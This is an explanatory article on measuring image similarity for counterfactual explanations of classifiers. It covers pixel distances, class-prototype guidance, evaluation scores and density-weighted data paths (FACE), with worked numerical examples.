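# Measuring similarity between images for counterfactual explanations: class prototypes, paths through data and contrastive regions

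## Why the distance between two images matters for explaining a classifier

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method for people affected by such decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the bank would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. This gives the applicant something to act on or contest without needing to know how the bank's system works.

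Counterfactual explanations can also be given for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. To explain the classification of a query image, someone chooses a target class and looks for a counterfactual image, an altered version of the query image that is close to it by some measure and that the classifier assigns to the target class. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reproduces an example with handwritten digits, in which the alteration shows that the classifier relies heavily on the lower-left line to tell a six from a five. The counterfactual has to be close to the query image because any picture of a five would be classified as a five, but one in different handwriting and at a different size would show very little about which features of this particular six the classifier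 used.

### The search for the nearest input with another answer

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the task as a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ f(x)

The query x is a list of numbers, one for each field of a form or each pixel of an image. The candidate x′ is another such list, f is the classifier, and y′ is the target class. The distance d turns the difference between x and x′ into a single number, which is zero when they are identical. The classifier is given and the person asking picks y′, so d is the part left to design.

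A hard constraint is awkward for the optimisers that train neural networks. Wachter and colleagues therefore turn it into a penalty:

minimise λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) over all x′

In this version f(x′) is a score, y′ is the target score, and λ sets how heavily the gap between them is weighted. The method solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, the method runs it from several random starting points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as further explanations.

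The explanation depends heavily on d, even with only three input fields. The same paper has a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction slightly above the mean. Under the squared Euclidean distance (the sum of squared differences), the closest values that would make the prediction exactly average were a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When the distance allowed for the different spreads of the fields, they were 3.0 and 34. Under the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and only the exam score changed, to 34. For a second student, the squared Euclidean distance produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

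The recommended distance is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k from its own median across the dataset. Dividing by it lets a feature that varies a lot move further at the same cost. The absolute values encourage sparsity, the property of changing few features. Under a squared distance, ten changes of 0.1 cost a tenth as much as one change of 1, so the optimiser spreads the change thinly. Absolute values price the two options equally, and the change tends to go wherever it has most effect.

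### Where "closest" comes from

Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs. The phrase comes from the philosophy of conditional sentences. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, holds that "if it were that A, then it would be that C" is true when some world where A and C are both true is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

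Lewis did not say what overall similarity consists in, and called the analysis "extremely vague" and "only a skeleton". Many respects of likeness contribute to overall similarity, and their weights vary with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that New York and San Francisco may count as similar in a discussion about the cost of living but not in one about topography. In 1979 Lewis considered this flexibility a virtue, but Freiesleben reports that Lewis later conceded it was the framework's weak spot. Hájek has since objected, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, to both "most" and "similar" in the phrase "most similar".

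Lewis offered a procedure for finding the weights. He starts with counterfactuals that are clearly true, such as "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust", and looks for a similarity relation that makes them true. Someone explaining a classifier can hardly work in that order, because they need the distance to find the counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues let the choice of distance depend on the case, and offer their weighted sum only as a sensible first try.

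### What pixel distances measure

For images the obvious first try is a pixel distance, one that uses pixel differences and nothing else. Three are in common use:

- L1 is the sum of the absolute differences.
- L2, the Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- L-infinity is the largest single difference.

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose one such image shows the digit 1 as a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels high. Moving the stroke sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels from white to black and another 20 from black to white, so 40 pixels change by 1. A slight loss of contrast would instead raise every black pixel to 0.1 and lower every white pixel to 0.9. Adding a horizontal bar of eight white pixels at the top of the original stroke would turn the 1 into a 7.

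| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke moves sideways by one pixel | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.1 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Eight-pixel bar turns the 1 into a 7 | 8 | 2.8 | 1 |

The moved stroke is a smaller change than the loss of contrast under L1, but a larger one under L2 and L-infinity. A person would say that neither changes which digit the image shows. Only the bar does that, yet it is the smallest of the three changes under L1, and under L2 it is the same size as a loss of contrast that a viewer might not notice.

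These distances don't account for where pixels lie relative to one another. Moving the stroke by ten pixels gives the same three numbers as moving it by one. Scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way, so that neither shows anything, also leaves all three distances unchanged. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls L2 a poor proxy for human perception.

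Weighting by median absolute deviation does not help much for images, since it was designed for fields in different units and pixels all have the same unit. The formula also divides by zero when a pixel is black in more than half of the images, because its median absolute deviation is then zero.

### Why the same search gives advice on a form and noise on a picture

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the classifier gets wrong by human judgement. Researchers had been producing such images for several years before anyone proposed counterfactual explanations, using almost the same search. Wachter and colleagues point to DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, and call this "a counterfactual by a different name". On a loan form the search returns a higher income, but on a photograph it typically returns the same photograph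 with a speckle too faint for any viewer to notice, which the classifier labels differently.

Part of the difference is what the numbers represent. Income and exam scores already mean something to the applicant, so a change in them is easy to understand as an explanation. Browne and Swift point out that this holds even when the explanation is damning. If a hiring decision would have gone the other way for an applicant of another race, that explains the decision, even though it does not justify it. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, and limiting the change to a few pixels does not solve this problem. Browne and Swift cite experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel was enough, in the majority of cases, to make a network misclassify an image.

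The number of input features also matters. Suppose that changing any one pixel by 0.1 can shift the classifier's score by 0.02 towards the target class. Changing all 784 pixels could then shift the score by almost 16, while five such changes on a five-field form would shift it by only 0.1. This example simplifies an early account of adversarial examples, in which they result from the nearly linear behaviour of many networks. That account is contested, and Freiesleben cites later work that found linearity neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples.

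In Freiesleben's own account, a classifier performs well on images like those it was trained on but has to extrapolate everywhere else, which is nearly all of the space of possible images. There are only a few classes, and the training images of one class lie far from those of another. A search for the nearest point with a different label will therefore probably stop between classes, at an input unlike anything in the training data, where the label is unreliable. This is less of a problem for forms, because their fields depend on each other in simpler ways, the models tend to extrapolate better, and a sparse change leaves most of those dependencies intact.

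On that account, the distance is only partly responsible. Zaher and colleagues hold that a better distance could separate explanations from adversarial examples, while Browne and Swift hold that it could not.

### Keeping the search among real images

Wachter and colleagues concluded from the speckled photographs that it matters at least as much for a counterfactual to come from a *possible* world as from a close one. Adversarial images seemed to them to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". This space, usually called the data manifold, is the small part of the space of all possible images that contains the realistic ones. Even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ different images, and almost all of them would look like static.

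Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, state the problem with this requirement built in:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to a changed class and x′ ∈ M

where M is the data manifold and d is a distance along it. Nobody has a formula for M, so every method needs a stand-in.

One common stand-in is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, perhaps a few dozen instead of 784, and the decoder turns that list back into an image. The space of these lists is called the latent space. The networks are trained to make the output image match the input. The list is too short to record arbitrary pixel patterns, so training favours features that recur across the data, such as the slant or thickness of a digit's strokes. An image that the autoencoder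 reproduces badly is therefore probably unrealistic. The latent space also provides another way to measure distance, since two digits that differ only in slant may have similar lists but very different pixels. However, Zaher and colleagues warn that decoders stretch and bend the latent space, so the straight-line distance between two lists can be a poor measure of how the corresponding images are related.

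### What researchers score

Without an agreed distance, researchers compare methods on several measures at once. *DocVCE* (2025), a study of scanned documents, has a typical set. The flip rate is the share of counterfactual images that do change the classifier's decision. For closeness there are L1, L2 and LPIPS, which compares the internal responses of an already trained network to the two images. For realism there is FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images. A trained network converts every image into a list of features, and each set is then reduced to the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

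FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero.

These measures often rank methods differently. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports results for a classifier that judges age from photographs of faces. DiME, an explanation method from 2022, flipped 94.55% of decisions with an FID of 17.8. ACE, from 2023, flipped only 63.45%, but it had a better FID of 9.7 and an LPIPS about a quarter of DiME's. Which method is better depends on what the reader wants. The realism scores also conflict, since DiME does better than ACE on sFID, a variant of FID.

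*Looking in the mirror* (2025) reports that two older methods, REVISE and CEM, sometimes failed to converge on a counterfactual, yet had the best L1, LPIPS and FID of the methods compared. This is probably because barely changed images stay close to their originals and, as a set, still look like photographs. A good closeness score can therefore mean that a method found a small, informative change or that it did very little. The flip rate alone does not resolve this ambiguity, because adversarial noise also flips decisions.

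Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, go further and report neither FID nor any pixel distance. They argue that proximity "rewards the wrong thing", because many small changes scattered over an image score well but tell the user nothing, whereas a readable counterfactual clearly changes one factor. They object more to the usual scores than to closeness itself, since they still want everything except that one factor to stay the same.

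### Early proposals for images

Freiesleben highlighted three attempts to define similarity between images meaningfully. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) used class prototypes, points that each represent a whole class, to make the altered image more typical of the target class. Poyiadzi and colleagues (2020) accepted a counterfactual only if a path of small steps through regions dense with real data connects it to the query image. Goyal and colleagues (2019) took a real image that the classifier assigns to the target class and looked for regions that change the classifier's prediction when copied into the query image.

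Later work has mostly used generative models, networks that produce new images resembling their training data, to keep counterfactuals realistic. As early as 2019, REVISE searched for counterfactuals in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can also generate new examples. Bender and colleagues reported in 2026 that the field had since moved rapidly from such models to diffusion and flow-matching models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps.

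## Steering the change towards a class prototype

Restricting the search to realistic images does not guarantee a useful counterfactual. If the query image shows a five, a slightly altered five is also realistic, but the classifier may label it a three. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, therefore also require a counterfactual image to look like a member of the class the classifier now assigns it to.

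Van Looveren and Klaise explain the idea with house prices. A model values a house below £500,000, and the owner wants to know what would bring it above that figure. Adding bedrooms alone is enough. The altered house differs from a real one in a single feature, so it still lies fairly close to the overall data. But it is unusual among houses worth more than £500,000, because it has the floor area of a cheaper house. They therefore do not consider this counterfactual very interpretable. By "interpretable" they mean close to the training data, especially that of the new class. This definition is statistical, and they did not check it against human judgement.

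### Building the loss

The method adds a change δ to the query image x₀ and searches for the δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

L = c · Lpred + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + Lauto + Lproto

The first term pushes the altered image out of its original class:

Lpred = max(p₀ − p₁, −κ)

Here p₀ is the probability the classifier gives the original class, and p₁ is the highest probability it gives any other class. If "five" gets 0.7 and the runner-up, "three", gets 0.2, the term equals 0.5. The constant κ limits how far the term can fall below zero. The experiments set κ to zero, so the term has no further effect once another class is as probable as the original. Nobody has to name a target class in advance, since p₁ can come from any other class.

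The next two terms, together known as the elastic net, combine the L1 norm, which favours sparse changes, with a squared L2 norm, which heavily penalises large changes to single pixels. The elastic net still measures distance pixel by pixel, so at β = 0.1, the value in the experiments, it penalises moving the stroke of the earlier 1 sideways by one pixel five times as much as adding the bar that turns it into a 7. The optimiser also resets to zero any pixel change smaller than β, which here is a tenth of the range from black to white. This removes faint speckle but can leave a few stronger changes that mean nothing to a viewer.

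The autoencoder term comes from Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, who wanted explanations to mention what is absent from an input as well as what is present. A doctor who sees a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills will probably diagnose flu rather than pneumonia, and the missing symptoms are part of the reason. Dhurandhar and colleagues call such absences pertinent negatives. In one of their examples, a handwritten 3 counts as a 3 partly because it lacks a short horizontal line at the top, which would make the classifier label it a 5. Their contrastive explanation method (CEM) finds these absences with the same prediction term and elastic net, but it may only add to the image and never erase. To keep the additions realistic, it also includes

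Lauto = γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

where AE(x) is the autoencoder's reproduction of x and γ is a weight. The worse the autoencoder reproduces the altered image, the higher the cost.

An autoencoder trained on all ten digits penalises images that don't look like digits, but it doesn't favour any particular digit. Van Looveren and Klaise give an example in which the loss without the prototype term turned a five into an image that the classifier labelled a three. The image still looked like a five, and the autoencoder reproduced it as a clear five. The search had satisfied every term in the loss without producing an image that resembled a three. The prototype term addresses this by steering the change towards a class prototype.

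### Choosing the prototype

The prototypes come from the encoder half of the autoencoder and a sample of training images. The classifier first labels the sample, so the class "three" contains whatever the classifier labels a three, mistakes included. The encoder then turns each image into a point in latent space. For every class i, the method ranks the members by their distance from the encoded query image and averages the K nearest:

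protoᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ ENC(xₖⁱ), for k = 1 to K

An average is a natural choice because no other point has a smaller total squared distance to the K encodings. The method then takes the class j, other than the original class, whose prototype lies nearest to the encoded query image, and adds the last term of the loss:

Lproto = θ‖ENC(x₀ + δ) − protoⱼ‖₂²

The weight θ sets how much closeness to the prototype counts in the search. Because the prototype depends on which members of the class are nearest to the original image, two images of a five can have different prototypes for "three".

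An invented example with a two-dimensional latent space shows how much K matters. Suppose the encoder places the query image at (0, 0), three images of class 3 at (2, 0), (2, 2) and (6, 4), and three images of class 8 at (−1, 3), (1, 3) and (0, 3.6).

| K | Prototype of class 3 | Distance from query | Prototype of class 8 | Distance from query | Class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2.24 | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
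| 3 | (3.33, 2) | 3.89 | (0, 3.2) | 3.2 | 8 |

With K = 2, the explanation shows how the query image would have to change to become a three. With K = 3, the distant member at (6, 4) moves the first prototype farther away, so the explanation shows a change towards an eight instead, even though the classifier and query image are the same. A user who wants a particular target class could avoid this by using that class's prototype directly, although K would still affect where the prototype lies.

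Van Looveren and Klaise tested prototypes on handwritten digits, averaging K = 2, 5, 20 or all members of the class. Interpretability scores improved at first as K grew, but worsened when the prototype averaged the whole class. They argue that a small K selects members near the border with the original class, which are not very typical, while the whole class includes members that border on unrelated classes. They give no rule for choosing K on a new dataset.

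For data without an encoder, another version stores the members of each class in a k-d tree, a data structure for quickly finding the nearest stored points. Each class's prototype is then its k-th nearest member, with no averaging, and the nearest prototype among the other classes becomes the target. This version uses Euclidean distance between the original features both for choosing the target and for pulling the counterfactual towards it. For images that would mean comparing pixels again, and Van Looveren and Klaise used this version only on tables of measurements.

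### Searching without access to the classifier's internals

To reduce Lpred, the optimiser needs the rate at which the classifier's output changes with each pixel. Anyone with access to the network's internals can compute these rates directly. Without that access, the optimiser has to estimate them by raising and lowering each pixel slightly and comparing the classifier's outputs. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 classifier calls per step.

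The prototype term needs no such calls because it runs through the encoder, whose internals the user does have. It also moves the image towards another class without Lpred. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore dropped Lpred and called the classifier once per step, to check whether the label had changed. A hundred steps took 0.53 seconds on a laptop, compared with 54.64 seconds for the version with Lpred and no prototype term.

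Without Lpred, however, the explanation is less informative about the classifier, which influences the search only through the labels it gave the sample and the yes-or-no check at each step. From the same starting point, the search would follow the same route for any two classifiers that labelled the sample identically, even if they relied on quite different features. Only the point where the label changed could differ.

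### The experiment on handwritten digits

Van Looveren and Klaise compared six versions of the loss on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They set K to 5, took 50 test images of each digit and ran every search from three random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactual images per version.

To score the results, they trained one autoencoder on each digit and another on all ten. The first score compares how well two of these reproduce the counterfactual image x′:

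IM1 = ‖x′ − AEₙₑw(x′)‖₂² / (‖x′ − AEₒₗd(x′)‖₂² + ε)

AEₙₑw is the autoencoder for the class that the classifier now assigns, AEₒₗd is the one for the original class, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A value below 1 means that the image looks more like its new class than its old one. The second score compares two reproductions of x′ with each other:

IM2 = ‖AEₙₑw(x′) − AE(x′)‖₂² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

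where AE is the autoencoder for all ten digits. A low value means that knowing the new class makes little difference to the reproduction, as it should for an ordinary member of that class. For the five that the classifier labelled a three, IM1 was 1.81 and IM2 was 0.15. A more convincing counterfactual six scored 1.04 and 0.12.

| Loss | Terms besides the elastic net | Seconds | Gradient steps | IM1 | IM2 |
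|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | prediction | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 0.165 |
| B | prediction, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 0.160 |
| C | prediction, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 0.109 |
| D | prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 0.126 |
| E | prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| F | autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 0.127 |

Adding the prototype term to loss A cut the search time by 77% and IM1 by 26%. Adding only the autoencoder term reduced IM1 by 13% and barely changed IM2. Under loss A, the search spent most of its time finding a workable value of c. If c is too small, the elastic net cancels every change, and if c is too large, the change is no longer sparse.

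No version brought the average IM1 below 1, so even the best did not, on average, produce images that the new class's autoencoder reproduced better than the old class's did. Both scores also improve as images get closer to the new class, and the prototype term pulls images towards that class, so some of the improvement follows from the choice of scores. IM1 is worse when the autoencoder term is added to a prototype term (higher for D than for C, and for F than for E). The autoencoder term may not be the cause, because Van Looveren and Klaise halved θ whenever they used the two terms together, and the weaker pull towards the prototype could account for the difference.

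A separate statistical test gives some support. It compared the counterfactual images with real digits, using features from inside the classifier. For classes with more than 200 images to compare, the test mostly rejected the images from losses A and B, the two without prototypes, as poor imitations of the real class. When all the classes were pooled, it rarely rejected the images from loss A, because barely altered fives labelled "three" and barely altered threes labelled "five" still look like real digits as a set. A realism score that ignores the new label therefore cannot detect the problem that class prototypes are meant to solve, which supports the case for using them.

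The counterfactual images were also spread unevenly across the classes. In the larger batch of images for this test, the classifier labelled 2,819 of the 5,377 counterfactual images from loss B as eights and only 8 as ones. When the prototype term replaced the autoencoder term, the most common class was nine, with 1,017 of 5,206 images, and 88 images became ones. Leaving the target class open therefore affects which contrasts a user sees.

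The counterfactuals became more typical, but the changes became less sparse. Loss A produced the sparsest changes, as expected, because it optimizes for little besides sparsity. Turning a five into a convincing three requires changing more pixels than merely getting it labelled "three". On a table of 30 measurements of cell nuclei from breast tissue, the k-d tree version reduced IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94 and search time by 87%, again with less sparse changes.

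### Classes with several typical forms

Some people write a seven with a dash through the stem and others without one, and an average of the two may resemble neither. Averaging only the K nearest members reduces the problem but does not ensure that those members have the same form. In the invented example above, the K = 3 prototype of class 3 lies in an empty spot, 1.33 from the closest member of the class.

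Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, give each class several prototypes. They use the classifier's labels to train a variational autoencoder whose latent space has a fixed number of clusters for each class. The centre of each cluster is a prototype. The method then draws a straight line from the encoded query image to each centre of the target class, decodes points along the line and has the classifier label them. With three clusters per class on MNIST, an image of a five became three differently written sevens, one of them with a dash. A user who did not want the dash could rule it out by penalising bright pixels in that area.

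On a line from the query image to a cluster centre, the first point to receive the new label stays close to the query. Jiang and colleagues value the centre for its stability, since small changes to the query do not affect it. But the centre is the same for every query, so on its own it carries no information about any particular image. Someone who wants to know why the classifier labelled one image a five would learn more from the earlier points on the line. The digits were only an illustration, and all the measured results came from four tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit and income.

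Jain, Sangroya and Vig (2025), in *DifCluE*, tested the idea that a class can have several forms on photographs of faces. They used a diffusion autoencoder, which combines an encoder with a diffusion model as decoder, and split the encodings of a class into clusters. They fitted a linear classifier to the clusters to find a direction for each one, then moved the query's encoding in that direction to produce a counterfactual of that form. They created classes with two known forms by merging labels, for example by putting blond hair and a fringe into one class, and used a separate network to check whether each counterfactual image showed one of the merged attributes. Across four pairs of attributes, 83% of the counterfactuals did, compared with 53% for DISSECT, a method from 2021.

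This is better evidence than an illustration, but the task was easier than a real one because Jain and colleagues knew that each class had two forms and asked for two clusters. In their motivating example, malignant skin lesions can be asymmetrical, unevenly coloured or irregular at the border, and nobody can say in advance how many clusters these should make. The directions also come from a classifier fitted to the autoencoder's encodings, so they show how the labelled groups differ but not necessarily what another image classifier relies on.

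A third approach replaces the prototype with a measure of how densely the target class fills each part of the latent space. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, compute this density exactly with a normalising flow, a network built from reversible steps. Their loss penalises an encoding z′ by −log p(z′ | y′), which is large where members of the target class y′ are rare. A class with two forms can have two dense regions with a sparse one between them, and the search can settle in either dense region. This approach doesn't require choosing K, but users still have to weigh density against closeness.

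On MNIST, their method reached a log density of −120.7, against −134.1 and −135.7 for two older latent-space methods, CLARITY and REVISE. But its images were further from the originals, with an L2 distance of 16.0 compared with about 13.8. As with the prototype term, more typical images required larger changes.

### What the encoder contributes

All these methods measure typicality in a latent space, so their results depend on what information the encoder keeps. The encoder that Van Looveren and Klaise used on MNIST reduces an image's 784 pixels to a 14 by 14 grid of numbers, each computed from a patch of at most ten by ten pixels around the corresponding position. If a digit moves sideways, its encoding therefore moves too, and the distance between the old and new encodings can be large even though the digit is the same. Pixel distance, which latent distance was meant to improve on, has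 the same problem. Another encoder might do better, but the prototypes, the chosen class and the final image would probably all change with it.

Density in latent space has a similar weakness, because an encoding can apparently lie in a dense region and still decode to a poor image. On photographs of faces, REVISE had a slightly higher log density than the method of Lenkiewicz and colleagues (−1,909 against −1,951) but a much worse FID (443 against 124).

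One way to avoid a separate encoder is to use a classifier that already consists of prototypes. Kaden, Reuss and Villmann (2026), in *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers*, work with models that store a few prototypes per class and give each input the label of the nearest one. The border between two prototypes is then a flat surface halfway between them, and simple geometry gives the counterfactual without any search. Suppose the prototype of the present class lies at (0, 0), that of the target class at (4, 0), and the query at (1, 2). The border is the line where the first coordinate equals 2. Kaden and colleagues propose three points on it:

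- the nearest point to the query, here (2, 2)
- the point reached by moving from the query straight towards the target prototype, here (2, 1.33)
- the midpoint between the two prototypes, here (2, 0), which ignores the query's exact position.

They argue that the distance used for the counterfactual must match the one the model uses to classify. The prototypes are then the ones the classifier relies on, which a separate encoder cannot guarantee. However, matching the distances does not make the distance meaningful to a person. Their MNIST examples use a standard classifier of this type with three prototypes per class, and the three kinds of counterfactual look substantially different. The approach also does not help explain an existing deep network.

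For deep networks, *Looking in the mirror* similarly objects that separate encoders neglect the classifier's own features and decision boundaries. Its method, Mirror-CFE, reflects the query's features across a decision boundary inside the classifier and then turns the result into an image. This removes the separate encoder, but turning features into pixels still requires a trained network.

### Faces and medical images

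The original experiment used images of 784 pixels, whereas Lenkiewicz and colleagues used faces at 256 by 256. Every method they compared changed all the decisions about whether a face was smiling. Their own method had the best LPIPS (0.21, against 0.244 for CLARITY), but CLARITY had the better FID (105 against 124). They did not test the original prototype loss or any diffusion method, and Jain and colleagues compared their own method only with DISSECT. These studies show that class structure can guide changes to faces, but not whether the prototype loss would work on them. Portraits also have similar layouts, so averaging is safer for them than it would be for street scenes. Prototypes can also guide newer image generators. *Patronus* (2025) describes a diffusion model whose output responds to prototypes learned in training, although these prototypes explain the generator and not a classifier.

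For medical images, the most relevant idea is to separate the features that define a class from those that belong to the individual. The prototype term pulls the whole encoding towards the class prototype, including the parts that record a digit's slant or thickness, so it can change features unrelated to the class. *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (2024) instead gives every image two codes, one for class features and one for everything else. The method keeps the second code fixed and shifts the first along a guided path until the classification changes.

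An earlier study, *Active Globally Explainable Learning for Medical Images via Class Association Embedding* (2023), examined the class codes of retinal scans. The lesions in the scans grew steadily larger along straight lines from the centre of the normal class. Scans with drusen, deposits beneath the retina, lay close to the route from normal eyes to those with abnormal blood vessel growth, a condition that drusen can develop into. An encoder can thus arrange scans of a disease in a medically sensible order. This is encouraging for a method that depends on class centres, but it does not show that a particular classifier relies on the same order.

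Medical datasets are often too small to train a good encoder, so Dhurandhar and colleagues left out the autoencoder term on a set of brain scans. More recent medical work does not always aim for typicality either. A scan that a classifier labels tumour-free has no tumour to highlight, so an explanation has to show what would have changed the label. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) constructs images that show this and judges them by how close they stay to the original scan, without requiring them to resemble a typical tumour.

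## Allowing only changes that follow a path through real data

A class prototype makes the end point of a change more typical but doesn't restrict the route to it. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue in *FACE* that the route matters too. They were concerned with advice to people, such as a bank telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary. The bank may have many customers with that salary, so the target is realistic, but the applicant probably can't reach it without first gaining new skills.

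The method "feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations", presented at a conference in 2020, accepts a counterfactual only if it lies at the end of a data path, a chain of small steps from the query through dense data.

### Four answers to the same query

Poyiadzi and colleagues make their case with a scatter plot of a query and four points, all of which the classifier assigns to the target class:

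- A is the nearest of the four by Euclidean distance, but it lies where there are few data.
- B is farther from the classifier's decision boundary, but it also lies in a sparse region.
- C lies among dense data and well clear of the boundary, but a sparse gap separates it from the query.
- D has the same advantages as C and a band of dense data connects it to the query, although it is farther away.

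They choose D. They reject A and B because classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near a decision boundary. An applicant who followed such advice might get the loan and then default on it. They object to C because the data contain no examples of the steps in between.

This makes the strong assumption that density can stand in for feasibility. The data are a snapshot of different people and don't record anyone changing. A bank with customers of every age has a dense path from age 50 to age 40, but nobody can follow it. Users therefore have to rule out some steps themselves. Poyiadzi and colleagues left it to future work to find out how well the paths match changes that people really make.

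### Weighting length by density

The method scores a path γ by its length, weighted by the density of the data along it:

D(γ) = ∫ f(p(γ(t))) · |γ′(t)| dt

Here γ(t) is the position on the path at time t, |γ′(t)| dt is the length of a very short stretch of it, and p is the density of the data. The function f turns the density at each point into a weight that multiplies the length there. If f always equals 1, the formula gives ordinary length. Poyiadzi and colleagues use f(p) = −log p in their experiments, which gives more weight to stretches through sparse regions.

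For a straight step between two data points, they multiply the length of the step by the cost at its midpoint. In an invented example, a direct step competes with a detour through denser data:

| Route | Steps | Length of each | Density | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 8.99 |
| Detour | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.30 |

The detour is half as long again, but it costs about a quarter as much, so it wins.

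This result depends on the units. Suppose the example has two features, both in centimetres, and we convert them to millimetres. Every length becomes ten times larger, and every density, which is a share of the data per unit of area, becomes a hundred times smaller. The direct step now has the lower total, 228.0 compared with 230.2 for the detour. The change in −log p grows with the number of features. For an image of 784 pixels, recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 adds about 4,344 to −log p everywhere.

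### Turning the data into a graph

FACE only considers paths that go from one training example to another, because no program can try every possible curve. Each example is a point in a graph, and edges connect examples that are close together. Poyiadzi and colleagues give three ways to weight the edges.

The most direct approach uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on every data point and adds up the bumps. Sajama and Orlitsky (2005), in *Estimating and Computing Density Based Distance Metrics*, showed that with such estimates, the lengths of shortest paths on a suitable graph converge to the correct density-weighted distance as the sample grows.

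The other two avoid estimating the density separately. A k-nearest-neighbour graph connects each example to its k nearest neighbours, and an epsilon graph connects all pairs no farther apart than a distance ε. With ℓ for the length of an edge, Poyiadzi and colleagues print these weights:

k-nearest-neighbour: w = f(k / (N η ℓ)) · ℓ

epsilon: w = f(εᵈ / ℓ) · ℓ

N is the number of examples, d is the number of features, and η is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. They credit the approach to Sajama and Orlitsky, but the k-nearest-neighbour weight comes from Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*. The original has ℓᵈ where the later paper has ℓ inside the brackets:

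w = f(k / (N η ℓᵈ)) · ℓ

The expression inside f needs the exponent d to estimate the density, because a ball that just reaches an example's k-th neighbour has volume ηℓᵈ and holds about k of the N examples. The epsilon formula seems to lack this exponent.

Restoring it does not make the formulas safe to use with −log p. Alamgir and von Luxburg proved their result for functions f that increase with density, whereas −log p decreases. When f decreases, the path with the lowest total weight tends to use many short edges. The k-nearest-neighbour formula treats every neighbour as if it were the k-th, so it overestimates the density along those edges. For the epsilon graph, the corrected formula with −log p gives an edge of length ε a weight of zero and every shorter edge a negative weight. Standard shortest-path searches can't handle negative weights properly. The kernel version is therefore the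 safest of the three, at least for data with few features, but −log p is still negative wherever the density exceeds 1.

Leaving out the edge weights would be worse. In a k-nearest-neighbour graph, edges are longer where data are sparse, so a path through a sparse region needs fewer edges. Alamgir and von Luxburg proved that if every edge counts the same, shortest paths tend to go through sparse regions, even when this means a large detour around dense ones.

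### Choosing where the path may end

The user sets a minimum for the classifier's confidence in the target class and, optionally, a minimum density. Every training example that meets these minimums is a candidate counterfactual. In a two-dimensional test with kernel density estimates, Poyiadzi and colleagues required a confidence of at least 0.75 and a density of at least 0.001.

The user can also forbid particular steps, such as a change of sex or a fall in age. An applicant who doesn't want to divorce can have the edges that represent a divorce removed. The printed pseudocode wrongly leaves out an edge only if the two examples are too far apart *and* the step is permitted, when it should leave out an edge if they are too far apart *or* the step is forbidden.

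Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight. It starts at the query with a total weight of zero and repeatedly visits the unvisited example that it can reach with the lowest total weight. The first candidate it visits is the counterfactual.

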